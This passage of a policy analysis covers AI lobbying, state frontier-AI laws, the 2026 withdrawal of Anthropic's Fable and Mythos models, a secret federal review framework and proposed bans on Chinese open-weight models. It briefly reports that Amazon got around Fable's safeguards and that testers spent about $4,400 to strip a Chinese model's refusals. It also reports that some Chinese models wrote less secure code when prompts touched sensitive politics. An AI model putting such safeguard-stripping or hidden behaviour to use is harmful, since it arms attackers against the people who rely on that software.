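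The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future's choice of target weakens its claim to defend start-ups, since the RAISE Act hardly affects them. Its supporters can answer that 50 different state laws would eventually hurt everyone. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes another purpose, punishing lawmakers who promote state rules. Whether a lawmaker's bill exempted small firms makes little difference to that purpose.

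The spending achieved little. Most of the Republicans whom either side supported in close races lost in November. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left. Brockman had already told staff that he did not plan to give a second $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

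### What experts on capture worry about

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts about which outcomes in the United States would count as regulatory capture and how companies might bring them about. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals over others.

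| How industry gains influence | Experts who mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems officials work on | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, for example by funding researchers | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status, when officials defer to prestigious companies | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

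Seventeen interviews cannot show how often capture happens, and a different group might have given different answers. The counts show what these experts thought worth mentioning, and nobody measured whether capture changed any law. Still, the study predicted the leaked draft better than Sacks did, since Anthropic had used its expertise to give lawmakers a weak, ready-made bill.

The study recommends more technical experts in government and independent funding for AI research. Either would help Congress regardless of a lab's motives. For example, a lawmaker whose own staff could write a testing clause would depend less on Anthropic for one.

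### What an exemption for small firms leaves open

The revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act spare start-ups a fixed cost that would be trivial for Google, so these laws are unlikely to drive many small firms out of business.

That cost may be modest in any case. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that a company selling a "high-risk" AI system worth €170,000, such as software that screens job applicants, would spend roughly €9,000 to €14,500 on compliance and checks. That is 5% to 9% of the price, but it is a poor guide to the cost for frontier models. METR's 11-week study inside Anthropic is a closer comparison. Its two and a half full-time staff would have cost about $260,000 at $500,000 a year each. A lab with $500 million in revenue could easily afford that, but would find a three-month delay much harder to bear.

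A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models would be trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10²⁶. If the threshold were instead a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, it would cover about 14 to 16 new models each year. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a California state department reviews the law's definitions annually, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

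Some small firms may not qualify for the exemption, because SB 53 adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* warns that these affiliates could include major investors. A small lab with Google as a major investor might then have to meet the same requirements as Google. Other small firms will face the rules indirectly, because a hospital that receives a safety framework from OpenAI may ask an exempt supplier for one too.

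The exemption can also leave dangerous models outside the main rules. A new lab with $2 billion from investors and no sales could train one of the most capable models in the world and still avoid the main duties in California and New York. It would have to publish a shorter report on the model, as every developer above the compute threshold must. Anthropic's alternative test, $1 billion a year spent on research and development, would cover such a lab. A cheaper model that could help someone make a pathogen would still be exempt unless lawmakers added a threshold based on what models can do. Anthropic's framework suggests that such a threshold may make sense later.

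A threshold doesn't affect who drafts the law or how much the law requires of companies above the threshold. Anthropic's October draft would not have burdened a start-up that trained no large models, so Sacks's complaint would not have applied. But the draft would have let the largest labs choose among evaluators who certified themselves, and California could not have ordered a lab to withdraw a model because of catastrophic risk.

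## Do restrictions aimed at particular developers protect the public or their competitors?

Restrictions on particular developers can protect both the public and those developers' competitors. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models and then asked OpenAI to limit a launch, both times over security fears. Competitors may have gained from these delays, but no public evidence shows that any competitor sought them for commercial reasons. Two House committee chairs also want to keep Chinese open-weight models out of federal work. Doing so would reduce some risks and help the American labs that have complained about those models.

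State laws such as California's apply to every company above a threshold, but an official who can restrict one company at a time can favour that company's competitors without writing a public rule.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs the order on voluntary access before release |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switches both off |
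| 26 June | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 for a small group at the government's request |
| 30 June | The department lifts its restrictions, and Fable returns the next day |
| 8 July | Axios reports that OpenAI has clearance for a broad launch |
| 4 August | Officials show the finished access framework to a few companies |
| 30 October | The government refuses to release any of its records on the framework |

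The June order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly creates no mandatory licence. Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export control powers instead, telling Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable or Mythos. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The letter covered foreigners worldwide, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

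Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and discussed it with officials. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down but no details of the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Agencies within the same department had tested Fable and approved its launch days before the release, according to The Irish Times (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026).

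The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said the bypass was simple and that other available models could do the same things. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request, thought the technique was one defenders use. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Officials also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used it.

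If Anthropic was right, the order did little for the public, because attackers could switch to another lab's model, and it would have sent customers to products with the same weakness. Restricting only Anthropic made sense if the administration was right that Fable gave attackers something new. Outsiders have little to judge by, since the government did not publish the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), the department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

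### Did a competitor arrange it?

Amazon is unlikely to have plotted the shutdown for commercial gain. It trains its own models, and in February it had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, but it had also put $13 billion into Anthropic and so stood to lose from the shutdown too. The Irish Times reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about frontier models in general. Amazon may not have started the conversation, because a source told Politico that the government had asked it for feedback on the model (quoted by Fortune (2026)).

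The Decoder, citing Axios, reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials in the hours before the order. A warning from a bank would be easier to trust than one from another lab, so officials should record who warned them and eventually publish that record.

The episode could also discourage the labs from warning each other. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, where members share jailbreaks. A lab that describes a weakness in its own model now has to consider that a competitor could take the description to the government and get the model withdrawn.

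Anthropic had another reason to suspect unfair treatment. The Defense Department had been fighting it since February and wanted to label it a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the restriction. The restriction on OpenAI two weeks later supports his denial, though it was much milder. OpenAI had to begin with a limited preview, while Anthropic had to withdraw products that customers were already using.

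It is not clear from the dates which developer benefited most. Anthropic's customers could not use Fable for 18 days, and some of them presumably tried OpenAI or Google. Fable was then back on sale for a week while GPT-5.6 was still awaiting clearance. Google does not appear to have faced a similar restriction that summer, so it may have gained the most, but nothing suggests that it asked for the restrictions on its competitors. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that such limits could hand Chinese competitors a victory.

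### A framework that few companies have read

The administration finished its access framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia know the details, according to the AI Now Institute. Other companies do not, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports concern that they may not take part because they know so little about it.

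Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports some of the framework's leaked terms. The framework covers closed models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither condition clearly. Several officials review each model, with no single agency in charge. During the review, which can last 30 days, the lab's own employees have only limited access to the model.

That last term could set a lab back more than the delayed launch. METR's researchers guessed that AI's help with research explained most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, so a lab that cannot use its best model for 30 days may fall behind in developing the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait lasts 14 days and keeps a new model out of only some research. The setback is smaller if staff have already used the model for months, which is more likely because officials have asked for models close to launch.

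A secret process can favour one lab even if every official is honest. Suppose Labs A and B submit equally good and safe models on the same day. The reviewers finish in 10 days with A's model because they have tested A's earlier models, but B's is unfamiliar and takes them 30. During the extra 20 days, customers sign $5 million of contracts a day. B would have won half of that business, so it loses $50 million in contracts.

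B cannot show that its review took too long, because it doesn't know what the reviewers were looking for or how long A waited. An official who wanted to help A could cause the same delay and leave the same evidence. A lab that has hired former officials may also be better at guessing what will satisfy the reviewers.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. The example is hypothetical, and the think tank opposes much of what Trump does. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of American politics, also concluded that the voluntary scheme was in practice compulsory preapproval. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the scheme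 an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the government's AI framework records in September. The government withheld all 30, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It has good reason to hide the hacking tests, which might give attackers ideas, but that does not explain why every page must stay secret.

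Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the hacking tests classified but publishing a threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. The government could also publish each review's start and end dates. These would give attackers almost no useful information, and they would let a developer see whether its review took longer than a competitor's.

Axios reported that the framework excludes open-weight models and expressly places no restrictions on them after release. Developers of these models therefore avoid the delay, which could help them catch up with the leaders. But some argue that the exclusion could push customers towards closed models that appear to have government approval (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Fortune). Some companies that work with open weights are unsure whether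 they could submit a model.

### Who gets a model early?

The June order lets the government help a lab choose the "trusted partners" that receive a powerful model before everyone else. OpenAI shared the names of its GPT-5.6 partners with the government, while PYMNTS describes them as approved by the administration. Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone. In late June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply specific partners before lifting the restrictions altogether.

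Labs also make these choices alone. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had similar tools. Its named partners included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all train competing models, but not OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had also invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so, which makes the list look less generous to competitors.

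Anthropic had a good safety reason to include them, because billions of people depend on their software. It also had a plausible reason to leave out a direct competitor, which might use early access to copy the model. Refusing access to a customer's competitor is harder to justify. JPMorgan Chase and the security firm CrowdStrike were both partners. A small security firm that has to wait three months for the same model may lose clients to CrowdStrike, and a small bank may be attacked before it can fix its systems.

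Government involvement could make access fairer. The June order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get better security tools. A lab interested only in revenue would seldom prioritise them. But the administration has not published its list of trusted partners, so outsiders cannot check whether these organisations are on it. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could secretly give one political party early access before an election and refuse the other.

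A fair early-access scheme would publish its criteria, so that a small security firm that met them could ask for the same access as CrowdStrike. It would name the recipients once they had fixed the urgent flaws. It would also limit early access to defensive work, so that recipients could use the model to repair their software but not to design new products.

### Chinese models in American companies

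The framework hardly affects Chinese developers. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", which are open-weight models from Moonshot and Alibaba (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Congress has been considering separate restrictions on these models.

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a joint investigation by their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. The chairs found that American companies choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, good and easy to adapt. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 customer exchanges a day. The maker of the coding tool Cursor built its main model on one from Moonshot.

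The House chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for the federal ban. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) lists these among 12 recommendations. Airbnb could still use Qwen to answer its guests. But a company with both federal and private customers might drop Chinese models even where they are allowed, to avoid running two systems.

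How much a ban would help depends on the risk.

| Risk | Would a ban in sensitive work help? |
|---|---|
| Hidden faults or insecure code | Yes, in the systems it covers |
| Private data reaching China | Not much, if the model runs on American servers |
| Dependence on Chinese suppliers | Partly, since private companies could still depend on them |
| Attackers using the model | No, because they can download it anyway |

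The evidence of hidden faults in Chinese models is worrying but limited. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers found some of these models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Nobody can rule out such behaviour by inspecting a model's weights, so it is reasonable to keep these models away from the controls of a power station. Sending data to China is a smaller problem because companies can run the models in the United States, as Airbnb does with Qwen. The committees agreed that this greatly reduces the risk, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

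The chairs compare Chinese AI with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American phone networks. DoorDash told the committees that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model inside a larger system but could move most of its other uses almost immediately, which only partly supports the comparison. But a company can rename and modify a model until its customers no longer know where it came from. The chairs also recommend requiring companies to disclose a product's underlying model, which would address this problem without excluding anyone.

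Their most alarming example concerns misuse. An American frontier developer reported in September that the newest model from Zhipu, or Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The developer competes with Zhipu, but NIST, the government's standards agency, also found that Zhipu's model was the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Testers spent about $4,400 to cut the model's refusal rate on dangerous requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. A ban on government purchases wouldn't stop attackers from running the model on their own computers.

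Stopping publication would be much harder. The US cannot make a Chinese company withdraw files that people have already copied. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) also argues that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Helping hospitals and utilities fix their software would protect them against attackers using any model, Chinese or American.

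### Who would gain from a ban?

The committees consulted frontier AI developers during their investigation, and those companies would gain from a ban on some of the closest substitutes for their models. Amazon would also gain, because its Ergo was the best American open-weight model in early December. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 84 days further behind the leaders than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A federal contractor that had to switch from Kimi to Ergo would get a noticeably weaker model, and one that switched to a closed model would probably pay more.

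The chairs recognise this problem. They found that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance, and they want a national effort to build one. If Congress funded that effort before imposing a broad ban, contractors would have an alternative and the closed labs would gain less from the ban. A ban on the most sensitive uses could come sooner, because a power company should not keep a suspect model just to save money.

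Chinese critics call the investigation protectionist. Experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) attributed it to fear of losing technological leadership and warned of higher costs for American companies. The Chinese state owns the newspaper and wants Chinese companies' models to spread. The warning about costs is still correct, and the chairs' own findings support it.

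### Complaints about copying

American labs also accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation is common and often harmless, as when a lab uses its own large model to train a small one, but the American labs object to competitors doing it without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

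Bot Mutiny recounts that on 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency assessed that six leading Chinese developers had copied American models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Because the agencies do not sell AI models, their assessment carries more weight than the labs' earlier complaints, though they may have relied partly on data from the labs.

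Copying does not explain all of China's progress. Yusuf Mahmood, a witness at an April hearing, accused Chinese companies of stealing American technology but accepted that they had "sometimes competed legitimately". The House chairs also cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year from selling training data to Chinese labs.

One reason to object to distillation is safety. A copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, and a developer that copies can catch up without doing the research that might have revealed the dangers. The commercial reason is at least as strong. If Lab A spends $1 billion on a model and a competitor can get most of its abilities for $20 million, the competitor can charge far less, so stopping the copying protects A's profits even when the copied model is harmless.

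In a March 2025 submission to the White House on the government's planned AI strategy, OpenAI proposed that the US and its closest partners ban Chinese models that threaten privacy or security. It described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" and compared the risk of relying on it with that of relying on Huawei. OpenAI also had an obvious commercial interest in the ban, because DeepSeek had released a cheap model close to OpenAI's best that January. The privacy argument applied to DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, but hardly to a copy of the model running on an American server.

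The same submission asked the government to protect American labs' freedom to train on copyrighted material. Authors and newspapers saw little difference between such training and what OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing. One difference is that Chinese developers allegedly used false accounts to break terms they had accepted. That is a reason to close the accounts and penalise the companies responsible, and the House chairs recommend penalties for illicit copying. Banning every Chinese model would also punish developers that had copied nothing, along with their American customers.

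A ban based on nationality would also ignore what a developer does about safety. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which undid about a sixth of its improvement over its predecessor. The released model was still far better at hacking than that predecessor, which had scored 33%.

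The removal may last longer than a refusal that users can train away for a few thousand dollars, although an attacker could try to teach the model the missing material. With a score of 81%, the model might still be too dangerous to publish. A rule based on tested abilities could block its release for that reason, and would apply equally to an American model with the same score. The rule would also give Moonshot a reason to remove more material, whereas a ban on all Chinese models would apply no matter how much Moonshot removed.
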